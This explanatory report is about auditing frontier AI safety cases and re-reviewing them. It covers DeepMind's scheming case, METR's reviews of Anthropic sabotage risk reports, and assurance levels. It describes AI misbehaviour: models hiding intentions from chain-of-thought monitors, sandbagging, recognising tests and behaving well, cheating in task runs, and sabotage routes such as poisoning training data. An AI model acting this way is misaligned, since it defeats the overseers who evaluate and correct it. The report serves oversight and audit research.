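They offered two counter-examples. One is the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024, which caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone. The other is the faulty code that Knight Capital, a trading firm, installed on 1 August 2012. It sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In both cases, the damage came from access to a powerful system and the failure of ordinary checks, not from skill at hiding.

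Knight Capital is the weaker example, because its loss was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. Google DeepMind could also reply that both events were accidents, while its argument is about deliberate sabotage. But the claim in the diagram doesn't exclude accidents. If a mistake can get past ordinary checks, a deliberate act that looks like a mistake might also get past them with less than top human-level stealth.

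The sources that Google DeepMind cited on situational awareness had a similar problem. They support the idea that deliberate scheming requires some awareness, but not that "basic" awareness is the right threshold. One of the two main sources also discusses alignment failures that require no awareness. An auditor doing a coverage check only confirms that a claim has evidence attached, and would have to read the cited papers to find that they support a weaker claim.

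### Grading the evidence

For each claim, two reviewers asked whether the test results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They chose from five grades: strong confirmation, moderate confirmation, weak confirmation, mixed or neutral, and disconfirmation.

| What the evidence should show | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tests represent the ability that matters | Moderate | Weak |
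| The model did poorly on the tests | Moderate | Moderate |
| The model lacks the ability in real use | Weak | Weak |

As with stealth, the results on situational awareness supported a claim about particular tests better than one about real use.

Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness checked much the same thing, namely whether the model noticed that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. A situationally aware model could still fail them because it gave up easily or used its tools badly, and a test limited to a single session cannot detect awareness that builds up over many sessions.

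Only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported the company's claim. One required the model to cover up its own actions, and the other required it to get prohibited content past a monitor. Poor results on a third test, of long-term strategic rule-breaking, could equally reflect poor planning. The other two tests were weak evidence against the claim. An auditor checking only coverage would count five tests of stealth and eleven of awareness, and might well give the company more credit for the awareness tests.

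### Likelihood ratios

The question behind these grades can be written as a likelihood ratio. Let C be the claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and let E be the model's failure on a test for that ability. The ratio is P(E|C) / P(E|not C), the probability of that failure if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

In an invented example, a model without the ability would fail the test 95% of the time. A model with the ability would still fail 40% of the time, because the testers gave it poor tools, the tasks did not suit it, or it held back. A failure is therefore about 2.4 times as likely (0.95/0.40) if the model lacks the ability. Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after a failure. A reviewer who began with even odds would end with odds of about 2.4 to 1 in favor of the claim that the model lacks the ability, a probability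 of about 70%.

For the same test score, the answer depends heavily on the 40% chance that a capable model would fail. If that chance were only 5%, the ratio would be 19 and the reviewer would end at 95%. If it were 80%, the reviewer would end at 54%, having learned almost nothing.

The result also depends on what the reviewer believed beforehand. A reviewer who was already 90% sure would end at about 96%, mostly because of that earlier belief, so Barrett, Fox and colleagues recommend looking at both how far the evidence moves a belief and where the belief ends up. They add that a second piece of evidence helps most when, given the first, it would be surprising unless the claim were true.

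Treating overlapping tests as independent can make the arithmetic badly wrong. Eleven independent tests, each with a likelihood ratio of 2.4, would turn even odds into more than 13,000 to 1. But if nine of the eleven are really the same test, there are only three independent tests, and the odds are about 13 to 1, or 93%.

The reviewers of the scheming case published no such numbers because they considered the probabilities highly subjective and the pieces of evidence too dependent on one another. The main disagreements were also about whether the tests measured the right thing and whether the results would carry over to real use, which precise arithmetic does not settle. The two people who tried the method found that it forced them to look at the evidence from different angles, but that its outputs were not directly useful. The reviewers were probably right to leave the numbers out, because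 readers would have compared a published 70% with another developer's 95% even though both would have been guesses.

### Residual risk and counter-cases

Some doubts will remain after any review. The reviewer needs a list of them, an estimate of the risk each one leaves, and a record that someone accepted that risk. Google DeepMind called the defeaters of its own safety case important but expected the case to hold in the near future. It did not estimate the remaining risk or explain why that risk was acceptable. The reviewers concluded that nobody could properly accept the risk on that basis.

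A coverage check catches part of this problem. In the illustrative check of this safety case, deliberate under-performance in tests was marked "only mentioned", because the company raised the doubt without answering it. But the doubt was recorded only in its own row, even though it also weakens the claims about stealth and situational awareness. Both claims were marked "argued", and both rely on the model having tried its best.

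The reviewers finished by writing three counter-cases. A counter-case is a complete argument, with its own claims and evidence, that the safety case fails to justify its conclusion, whereas a defeater targets one step. A counter-case does not have to show that harm will happen.

The first counter-case is that test results cannot support the conclusions the company draws from them. In other industries, a system that could cause severe harm may need a failure probability of around one in a billion, and no known method can demonstrate that by testing a system only from the outside. This objection is strong, but an auditor who fully accepted it would reject any safety case for a high-stakes AI system that rested on such tests alone.

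The second is that the company relies on human oversight without describing how it would work in practice. AI systems work faster than employees and produce more than people can realistically check, so oversight that is good enough for employees may be inadequate for AI systems.

In the third, the reviewers argue that testing a product is never enough without assurance about the organisation behind it. A test result applies to one version of a model and doesn't show whether the company controls later changes, protects the tests from interference, or has managers who can resist commercial pressure. An auditor working from a list of risks would probably miss these problems because none of them is itself a risk. Illinois's ten framework topics would work better here because they include internal governance.

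### What can be said for Google DeepMind

The reviewers write that the gaps they found reflect the state of the field and are not unique to Google DeepMind. If the safety case was a research exercise, many of their criticisms apply requirements for a purpose it was never meant to serve. The reviewers also acknowledge that the company may have a hazard analysis and a model of the system that it did not publish. An auditor with access to the company's files could ask whether these exist.

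They also deliberately took one side, setting out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counter the developer's natural bias toward concluding that it was. This approach is good for finding problems but poor for estimating how serious they are overall. Some of the findings concern the rules of the claims, arguments, evidence notation more than the reasoning. For example, the guidance discourages either-or arguments even when they are valid.

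The reviewers added ten defeaters. Google DeepMind does not appear to have published a reply, so it is hard to know which of them the company could have answered easily. The reviewers worried that public criticism might discourage developers from publishing safety cases, and this one was open to criticism partly because its argument was so clear.

### How much confidence a whole case deserves

A decision-maker may want one number for how much confidence a safety case deserves. Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried to calculate one for a small part of the cyberattack template by Goemans and colleagues. The claim was that a developer could detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days, with one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to shut the model down. The argument had seven components: the evidence for each of the three steps,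 a side-claim about each piece of evidence, and a side-claim that the steps follow one another without delay.

Multiplying invented confidence levels of between 60% and 90% for the seven components gave an overall confidence of about 17%. A more cautious method, which adds up the doubts and subtracts them from 100%, gave zero. To be 95% confident in the claim, a developer would need to be about 99.3% confident in each component, because 0.993 to the seventh power is roughly 0.95. A full safety case has many more components than this.

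Under these methods, every extra claim adds some doubt, so a thorough case scores lower than a careless one that skips steps. The multiplication also assumes that the components are independent and all necessary, but a claim with two separate lines of support could deserve more confidence than either line alone would justify.

The researchers also tried to make the inputs less subjective by using 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as a panel of experts. The copies made estimates, saw a summary of the group's answers and revised their own. On 100 forecasting questions, the panel's probabilities matched the outcomes better than those from the forecasting site Metaculus. The panel judged seven of eight defeaters in the cyberattack template 62% to 73% likely to hold. Repeated runs gave similar answers, which suggests the method is repeatable, but copies of one model can agree and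 still be wrong.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work with safety cases, of whom 13 had a negative view of numerical confidence methods and one had a positive view. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves advise using the results only for comparison, for instance to find the weakest part of an argument. An auditor could use such comparisons to decide which doubts to investigate first. The paper suggests starting with doubts about the logic, followed by any that would force large changes to the system, then ranking the rest by how likely they are to hold, how much they matter and how much work they would take.

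### Whether the decision-maker understands the case

Even a sound safety case is of limited use if the person who approves the system does not understand it. A good case used to be reasonable evidence that its writers understood the system, but developers now work under great time pressure, and AI can produce coherent-looking documents that nobody has thought through. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026) proposes making the decision-maker's understanding something that others can examine.

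Under the proposal, the decision-maker writes a Personal Understanding Statement covering the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision itself, and why this was the right decision to be considering. The decision-maker shows that they can reason about, explain, challenge and revise each of these, and predict how it would change. An auditor might ask an executive to explain, without AI assistance, what would happen to the argument if one test turned out to be invalid.

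Nobody has to understand everything, so the statement marks which parts the decision-maker understands directly and which depend on trusting someone else, with reasons for that trust. It also lists what the decision-maker does not understand and whether the decision depends on it. For example, a manager may not need to know how a test works internally if only its result matters.

The researchers tried the method for twelve weeks on an invented company, RobotCorp, that wanted to use a Gemini 2.5 coding agent to write software for robots working alongside people. They hoped to reuse Google DeepMind's scheming case but mostly could not, because it relied on Google's own oversight, which a customer does not get with the model. In their view, this reliance made the case in effect a control argument. RobotCorp also wanted to keep losses below $10 million, a hundredth of the $1 billion threshold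 the earlier reviewers had used. The team eventually changed the decision from deploying the agent to investing in more controls and evidence.

Their own safety case for RobotCorp listed 18 defeaters, many of them unresolved, and they had not derived its target of one in 10,000 from anything. This gives some support to the earlier remark that the problems in Google DeepMind's case reflect the state of the field, particularly as the two teams shared a leader and an expert in the method.

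The trial is only weak evidence that the proposal works. The team devised tests of understanding for all four subjects, but nobody took them. Encouragingly, people who had helped build the case discovered gaps in their own understanding when they wrote the statements. It is less clear how the method would work in a large company, where a chief executive may trust a chief technology officer, who trusts a head of research, who trusts the safety engineers. The researchers leave open how the chief executive could show that this trust is justified.

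## Having assessments checked again by others

A re-review is a fresh check of an assessment by someone who did not make it. In the outside review of Google DeepMind's scheming case, for example, the reviewers re-examined the company's own argument. An auditor's conclusions can also be re-reviewed, as regularly happens in financial auditing. In frontier AI, the fullest public record of re-review comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports.

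### Four forms of re-review

Suppose a developer reports that its model can't help anyone make a weapon because it scored too low on a biology test. Someone else can rerun the test, check whether it measures the right ability, or examine the whole argument from the score to the decision to release the model. If an auditor has already approved that argument, they can also review how the auditor reached that opinion. These checks tend to find different problems.

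| Form | What it can find | What it can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the tests | Coding errors, biased scoring, results that depend on the exact wording of a prompt | A badly chosen test, which gives the same misleading answer twice |
| Reviewing the method | Tests of the wrong ability, missing types of task or user | Mistakes the developer made while running the tests |
| Reviewing the whole argument | Hidden assumptions, circular reasoning, conclusions stronger than the evidence | Safeguards that work on paper but not in practice |
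| Inspecting the auditor's work | Opinions that the auditor's evidence does not support | Problems that auditing standards do not tell anyone to look for |

The first three rows draw on *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a guide from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. The guide groups these forms under "confirmation". It does not cover inspecting auditors, because it excludes auditing and legal compliance.

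Reviewers rarely repeat every test. According to the Frontier Model Forum, they more often choose results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. To repeat a test, they need a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, which can be hard to get. Even then, the results will not match perfectly, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Reviewing the method takes less computing power than repeating tests and is most useful early, while the developer can still change the tests. For example, a biologist might point out that questions about pathogens measure textbook knowledge rather than the ability to make a weapon.

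The guide also describes two other roles for outsiders. In "robustness" assessments, outsiders apply their own tests or try to break the safeguards. The new evidence can overturn a developer's conclusion even if every original test was run correctly. In "supplementation", outside specialists help the developer do its own assessment. That work should not count as a re-review, and a biologist who designed a company's test would be a poor choice to review it later.

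The guide describes members' practices and lets developers decide when to bring in outsiders and how thorough their review should be. The practical limits it mentions, such as cost and trade secrets, are real, but a company trying to avoid scrutiny would give the same reasons. An auditor should therefore ask for specifics when a developer refuses access on those grounds.

### The 2025 pilot

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that the company's deployed models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of sabotage that substantially contributes to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

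Anthropic gave a small team at METR an unredacted draft in August 2025, and later a draft of the internal review, sample data from its alignment tests, and internal evidence about the model's ability to act autonomously. The reviewers could question staff in a shared Slack channel. They also asked Anthropic to complete an "assurance checklist" of assumptions the argument depended on. For example, the company had to say whether it had ever seen the model deliberately underperform in tests, and whether it had shared everything essential for judging the model's dangerous abilities.

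To check the accuracy of the company's checklist answers, METR arranged to interview employees who had not seen them. It had completed only one interview by the time it finished the review, and that interview revealed no substantial inconsistencies.

METR's follow-up questions led to an important correction. Anthropic had first said that training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. That pressure matters because monitors read the reasoning for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for writing down such intentions, the model may keep them but learn not to write them down. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. A reviewer who had only read the draft could not have discovered this, and apparently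 its writers had not known it either.

METR agreed that the risk was low, both overall and along each of the report's nine routes to catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of future models. Its main disagreement was about hidden goals. Anthropic argued that the model, Claude Opus 4, could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that a model might pursue bad goals almost by instinct, or recognise a test, without reasoning about it in writing. It thought this unlikely in Opus 4, partly because of the model's limited abilities. METR also wanted to know how Anthropic had decided how complex sabotage would have to be, particularly for sabotaging safety research and poisoning training data.

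An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and six significant issues. The published version lists nine minor and three significant issues, some of them new. The exchange probably improved the report more than this drop suggests, because Anthropic also fixed problems that the reviewers raised in conversation.

For each claim, METR gave separate verdicts on the information provided, the rigor of the analysis and whether it agreed. An auditor could use the same format for a legally required list of risks, with a row for each sub-issue. Readers could then see where the auditor accepts a conclusion but not the argument for it.

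### The Claude Opus 4.6 review

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) appeared in March and took about three weeks, compared with more than two months for the pilot. Anthropic again provided an unredacted report and a draft of its internal review, and responded to more than two dozen questions. The reviewers also used their own measurements of the model.

The reviewers agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. They had two major objections. The first was that Opus 4.6 might recognise Anthropic's alignment tests as artificial and behave well for that reason, and the second was that it had misbehaved in ways those tests had not caught. When METR ran its own tests of how long a task each model could complete, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, against five for the previous model, though the two sets of runs were not strictly comparable. The reviewers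 marked themselves "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the assessment.

The other objection was that Anthropic had little evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Originally, three had called this likely and two had said it was already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR pointed out that being singled out for follow-up might have pressured them.

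In May 2026, METR reviewed a different section of Anthropic's February risk report, on models automating AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) criticised this section's reliance on a survey too, and added that AI could speed up research substantially and dangerously before automating all of it.

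Some answers to the reviewers' questions about Opus 4.6 were reassuring. For example, an automated scan for training tasks that might reward power-seeking had failed on 4% of the tasks, but Anthropic had checked by hand that these did not look worse than the rest. Anthropic also told METR that a worrying result on the model's skill at secretly completing suspicious side tasks came from experiments with methodological problems and was probably too high. This made the reviewers slightly less worried about that skill, but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered problems in the other experiments.

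Anthropic revised its report on 3 March, and METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones as a result. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, but instead it had the reviewers reword one minor issue that revealed too much about how it had trained the model.

The reviewers were more confident because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. An auditor who has to give an opinion before release would not have that evidence.

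The report also covered only eight routes to catastrophe and left out one, leaks that sabotage the developer. METR did not object to the omission and agreed that low risk along the eight routes meant low risk overall. There may have been a good reason to drop the route, but an auditor comparing the report with a fixed list would at least have asked why it was missing.

### Agreeing with a conclusion but not the argument for it

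By August 2026, Anthropic's argument was more complicated. Its *Risk Report* (2026) supports its conclusion about misalignment with eight main claims. These include claims that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several other kinds of misalignment.

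In October, three METR staff examined whether that argument justified the claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work "relatively lightweight" because they relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic again had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. Its feedback led to small changes that did not affect the conclusions. The review came out two months after the risk report, too late to improve the version the public had read.

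Jurkovic and colleagues thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk.

These views are consistent. An engineer might believe a footbridge is safe because only pedestrians use it, even though the calculations of its strength are badly wrong, but would not approve the same calculations for a road bridge. Similarly, a reviewer who thinks a model is safe because it is not capable enough to do much harm has little reason to trust the developer's next, more capable model. The assurance for that model would have to come from alignment training and safeguards, which the reviewers found less convincing.

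In a hypothetical example, a company's methods would find "low risk" 90% of the time if the risk was low, and 60% of the time if it was not. The finding is then only 1.5 times as likely when the risk is low (a likelihood ratio of 1.5), so it would move a reader from even odds to just 60% confidence that the risk is low. A reviewer might still be 90% confident because of other evidence about what the model can do. "The reviewer agrees that the risk is low" would be an accurate summary, but it would hide that the developer had not made its case.

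A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, so an auditor who agrees with its conclusion for reasons the case doesn't give should not pass it. The auditor could report that the risk is probably low but the case is inadequate, and say how much more capable a model could become before the judgement that the risk is low stopped being reliable.

### What readers cannot see

The October reviewers had seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its report. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, these examples made the company's monitoring look weaker than it did from the public evidence. Even a careful reader who saw only the public report would therefore probably have trusted the monitoring too much.

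Redactions mattered less in the earlier reviews. In the pilot, METR considered them reasonable and persuaded Anthropic to publish more about how it had ruled out large differences in ability between models. In March, redacted information had little influence on the conclusions. But in November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omitted most of the evidence its researchers had found most informative, because Anthropic had redacted it.

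In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder for others to check, but argued that explaining exactly what was speeding up the company's research would show others how to go faster and make the risks worse. This is a reasonable argument for hiding research methods, but a weaker one for hiding examples of monitoring failures, which would not help a competitor much, although they might help someone evade the monitoring.

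In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, objects to relying on private judgement at all at this stage. Cotra argues that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. If evidence stays secret, other researchers cannot work out which methods work, and auditors will have no sound standards to apply. The argument is persuasive for methods and test results, but some evidence, such as details of how to build a weapon, will have to stay secret whatever the state of the science.

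When evidence has to stay secret, the reviewer can still tell readers how it affected the verdict. METR now states whether a company used its right to redact and whether any important finding depends on the redacted material. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers four companies, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. Reviewers should also say whether the missing evidence makes the developer's case look stronger or weaker than it is. This reveals almost nothing secret, and would have warned readers about the monitoring.

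### How much a second reviewer adds

Suppose each of two reviewers misses a given flaw with probability p, and r is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if one reviewer's miss is no guide to the other's, and 1 if they always miss the same flaws. The probability that both miss the flaw is then

p² + r·p(1−p).

The first term is the probability if the reviewers are independent. The second is the covariance between their misses, which for two yes-or-no events with the same probability is r times p(1−p).

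If each reviewer misses 30% of flaws, two reviewers will both miss 9% if their misses are independent, and 19.5% if their misses have a correlation of 0.5. In a safety case with 20 flaws, one reviewer would miss six on average, two independent reviewers would both miss about two, and two correlated reviewers would both miss about four. The second reviewer would catch 70% of the flaws the first missed if their misses are independent, but only 35% if they are correlated.

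A less skilled but independent second reviewer can therefore be more useful than a better one who thinks like the first. If the independent reviewer missed half of all flaws, the two reviewers together would miss 15%, which is still better than 19.5%.

Correlation also makes agreement more reassuring than it should be. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting the animals that appear in both, and an auditor can estimate the number of flaws in the same way. With 20 flaws, our two correlated reviewers would each find about 14, with about 12 in common. The standard estimate is 14 × 14 ÷ 12, or about 16. The reviewers would already have found 16 different flaws between them, so they would conclude that almost none were left, when four remained.

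Several things can make reviewers miss the same flaws:

- Shared evidence. If both reviewers rely on the developer's report, neither will notice a test that the developer ran badly and described well. Jurkovic and colleagues had only the report. For a review of another section, METR had extensive internal data, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, even though the catastrophic risk was low.
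- Shared methods. Two teams that use the same tests or the same checklist will tend to have the same blind spots.
- Shared training. Machine learning researchers may all overlook something that a safety engineer would see immediately, such as a missing description of the system.
- Shared funders. Reviewers who depend on the same donors or clients may avoid the same awkward questions, even if nobody asks them to.

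Reviewers' misses remain somewhat correlated even when the reviewers have nothing in common, because some flaws are harder to find than others. Suppose half the flaws are easy and each reviewer misses 10% of them, while the other half are hard and each reviewer misses 50%. Each reviewer then misses 30% overall. Two reviewers working independently will both miss 13% of the flaws, mostly hard ones, rather than the 9% they would both miss if all flaws were equally hard to find. This is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.19.

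Reading another review first can also increase the correlation. In the pilot, METR received a draft of Anthropic's internal review soon after it began. This probably saved time, but it could have drawn METR's attention to problems that Anthropic's staff had already noticed. A simple precaution is for reviewers to write down their own doubts before they read anyone else's, as the reviewers of the Google DeepMind case did.

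Anthropic included a review by Claude in its August report on the risks of Claude models. Such a review is cheap and may catch real mistakes, but the reviewing model could share the blind spots of the model it is assessing, and it might have a reason to be lenient if it had bad goals. For automated reviews of training tasks, METR recommended using several different language models and, ideally, having people check the results.

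Nobody has published a good estimate of p or r for reviews of AI safety cases. A regulator could measure both by planting known flaws in a practice case, giving it to several teams and recording which ones each team found. The results would apply only to flaws like the planted ones, but they would at least show whether a second team was worth paying for.

### When reviewers disagree

Adding a second reviewer increases false alarms if either reviewer can block a release. If each independently rejects 10% of good safety cases, together they will block 19% of them. The audit process needs a way to settle disagreements without automatically favoring the stricter or the more lenient reviewer.

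It helps to find out what the reviewers disagree about. If one has seen evidence that the other has not, sharing it may settle the disagreement. Several issues in the Opus 4.6 review disappeared or became less serious when Anthropic supplied more information. METR labelled some of these "resolved by private correspondence", so readers know that the published report does not contain the answer.

Other disagreements are about what the evidence means. One reviewer might think a model failed a hacking test because it lacked the skill, and another might think it lacked the right tools. They could agree in advance on what result would change each reviewer's mind, then ask the developer to repeat the test with better tools. This is easier if the developer has made specific predictions, which is why METR asked Anthropic to state which tasks its model would be unable to do.

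Some disagreements are about how much risk to accept. Two reviewers might both estimate a one in 10,000 chance of disaster but disagree about whether that is low enough. More testing will not settle this, and neither reviewer has the authority to decide it, so they should refer the question to someone who does, such as a regulator.

A majority vote is a poor way to resolve any of these disagreements, because one reviewer in five may have found a real gap in an argument that the other four missed. Discussion has risks too, since the five Anthropic employees who changed their survey answers may have been persuaded by good arguments or may have felt outnumbered. Keeping the original answers alongside the revised ones lets readers consider both possibilities.

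If a doubt remains, the reviewers should publish it with an estimate of how much it matters. METR distinguishes minor issues, significant issues that do not affect the main conclusion, and critical issues that probably do. A rule could require the developer to resolve every critical issue before release and to answer significant ones in writing. METR's staff did not fully agree on how much Anthropic's progress had sped up, and said so when they published their November assessment, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

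### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that would check whether the auditor did the job properly, which a second review of the developer's argument does not reveal. They base it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Until then, the US accounting profession had largely policed itself.

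Every year, the board inspects firms that audit more than 100 public companies. It inspects smaller firms at least once every three years. Its inspectors choose some of a firm's completed audits, read the working papers, question the auditors and decide whether the auditors had enough evidence for their opinions. An equivalent body for AI could review a finished audit and check whether the auditor had tested the model that customers use, followed up on contradictory results and recorded its conflicts of interest.

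The board's staff reported that in about 40% of the audits they inspected in 2022, the auditor lacked sufficient evidence for its opinion. The figure rose to 46% in 2023 and fell to 39% in 2024. For the four largest firms, it was 26% in 2023 and 20% in 2024.

An auditor can approve accurate accounts without enough evidence, just as a developer can have a safe model and a poor safety case, so these figures do not mean that 40% of company accounts are wrong. The inspectors also choose many audits because they look risky, so the rate of deficiencies among all audits is probably lower. Early AI audits will probably have at least as many deficiencies as these, because accountants have had detailed standards and professional exams for decades and AI auditors have neither.

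Inspecting audits is harder without agreed standards for judging evidence. An accounting inspector can point to a rule that the auditor broke. If Cotra is right that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, an inspector of AI audits could often say only that they would have judged the evidence differently. A new inspection body could begin with facts that are easier to check, such as what the auditor saw and whether the written opinion went beyond it. It could then use the disagreements it came across to develop standards for judging the evidence.

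The body would also need the unredacted evidence. Otherwise its inspectors, like the public, could not tell whether an auditor had overlooked something in the withheld material. Another organisation would then hold some of the developers' most sensitive secrets, so the developers would reasonably want strict security.

Finally, inspectors can be too close to the firms they inspect. The accounting firm KPMG hired former staff of the oversight board and obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect, which let its auditors improve their paperwork beforehand. In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay a $50 million penalty for this and for cheating on internal training exams. The risk may be greater in AI safety, where far fewer people have the expertise to audit or inspect. It would help to require a waiting period before inspectors could join an audit firm, and to recruit some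 inspectors from fields such as aviation and nuclear safety. Inspectors from those fields would also be less likely to miss the same things as the auditors.

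## What the auditor can see, who pays, and how sure the verdict is

Limited access restricts what an auditor can conclude, just as Anthropic's redactions limited what readers could learn about its monitoring. An auditor who can only send prompts to a model cannot vouch for the company's test records, and reading documents alone is not enough to vouch for the model. Readers therefore need to know an audit's assurance level, which is how much confidence its conclusion deserves given what the auditor could see and test.

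### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers. Each level includes the access of the one below it. The last column gives their January 2026 estimate of when each level would be feasible.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What it takes on trust | What it can conclude | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | For weeks or a few months: the outputs of several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents and interviews | Most of what the company says, including about training | This system has no glaring problems that standard tests would reveal | Already |
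| AAL-2, moderate | For several months: some of the internals of key systems, samples of training and test logs, safety cases, decision records, and staff in many roles | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving it | The company ran its tests as described and followed its release procedure | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | For years: all models, training data, processes and decisions, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has no large undisclosed training runs | Possibly early 2027 |
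| AAL-4, very high | Continuously: tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | That nobody has an entirely new way to evade the checks | The company kept to agreed limits, even if it was trying to cheat | Possibly late 2027 |

The dates for the top two levels assumed that large investments would begin soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

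METR's reviews of Anthropic do not fit neatly into any level. The reviewers read unredacted reports, which is typical of AAL-2, but the October review relied on a single company document. It also included no tests of the models, although even an AAL-1 audit would include them.

A short audit of one system can be accurate and still mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways this can happen. The auditor may examine the best-known product while an internal model with fewer safeguards poses more risk. The company may add a tool or loosen a filter after the tests. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous when combined. The company may also protect its public service well but leave its model weights easy to steal. An AAL-1 audit can rule out few of these errors.

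Higher levels also cost more. The paper's very uncertain estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the levels above. Illinois requires audits only of companies with over $500 million in revenue, for which even AAL-2 would be a small expense. But the maximum Illinois fine for a first failure to have an audit is about the cost of an AAL-2 audit, so the fine alone gives a developer little reason to pay for a thorough one.

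### One risk at two levels

Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack without human supervision, one of the risks in the Illinois definition.

At AAL-1, the auditor spends three weeks giving the model hacking exercises, including some with its safety filters off. If the model fails them, the auditor can report finding no evidence in three weeks of testing that the model can carry out such an attack. It cannot conclude that the model is incapable of one, because a more skilled tester might have got better results, and because the auditor relies on the company's account of how the model was trained and what the company's own tests showed.

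At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests, looks inside the model for signs that it is deliberately underperforming, and checks that customers use the same model that was tested. The auditor can then report that the company ran its tests as described, that the repeated tests gave similar results, and that the findings apply to the released model. The auditor still cannot vouch for systems outside its sample, or rule out a secret version that the company trained specifically for hacking.

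In an invented example, there is a 20% chance that the model has the dangerous ability. If it does, an AAL-1 audit would detect it half the time and an AAL-2 audit 85% of the time, and neither audit raises false alarms. A clean AAL-1 audit would reduce the 20% to about 11%, and a clean AAL-2 audit to about 4%. A reader who saw only "no evidence of danger" in both reports would miss this difference.

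Limited access weakens an auditor's favorable findings much more than unfavorable ones. If the model breaks into a realistic test network in the first week, the auditor can report that the developer's claim is false without seeing the training logs.

An auditor also needs a way to report that it could not reach a conclusion. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors do. When auditing against a list of risks, the auditor could mark any risk it could not assess "unable to conclude" and state what it asked for, because leaving the risk out would make the audit's results look better than they were.

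### What an Illinois auditor can see

Under the Illinois Act, the auditor gets all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. This is a strong right to documents, but the enrolled text does not mention testing a model, interviewing staff or inspecting computer systems. An auditor could argue that it needs these, but "materials" most naturally means documents and records. With those alone, the auditor could often tell whether the developer followed its own release procedure, but not what a model can do.

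The developer may impose security rules on the auditor to protect trade secrets, confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. These rules can require confidentiality, limit review to the developer's premises, and restrict taking notes or copying, keeping or removing materials.

The concern about security is reasonable. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. But an auditor also needs its notes as evidence. If it reads thousands of log entries in a company office and can't write anything down, it will struggle to show later how it reached its conclusion, and anyone inspecting the audit will have little to check.

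Some precautions interfere less with the audit. Homewood and colleagues suggest recording which files each reviewer opens, and using secure reading rooms where reviewers check documents in and out. The auditor's working papers could also stay on the developer's premises, in a system that the developer cannot alter. Because the Act permits restrictions but does not require them, an auditor can negotiate them before accepting the job. Latham & Watkins advises developers to write their access rules into the auditor's contract well in advance, so an auditor that signs without reading those rules closely may be limited in what it can conclude.

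The Act has no procedure for resolving disputes over what is "reasonably necessary". Brundage and colleagues suggest independent mediation, which the two sides could include in the contract.

### Who can be the auditor, and who pays

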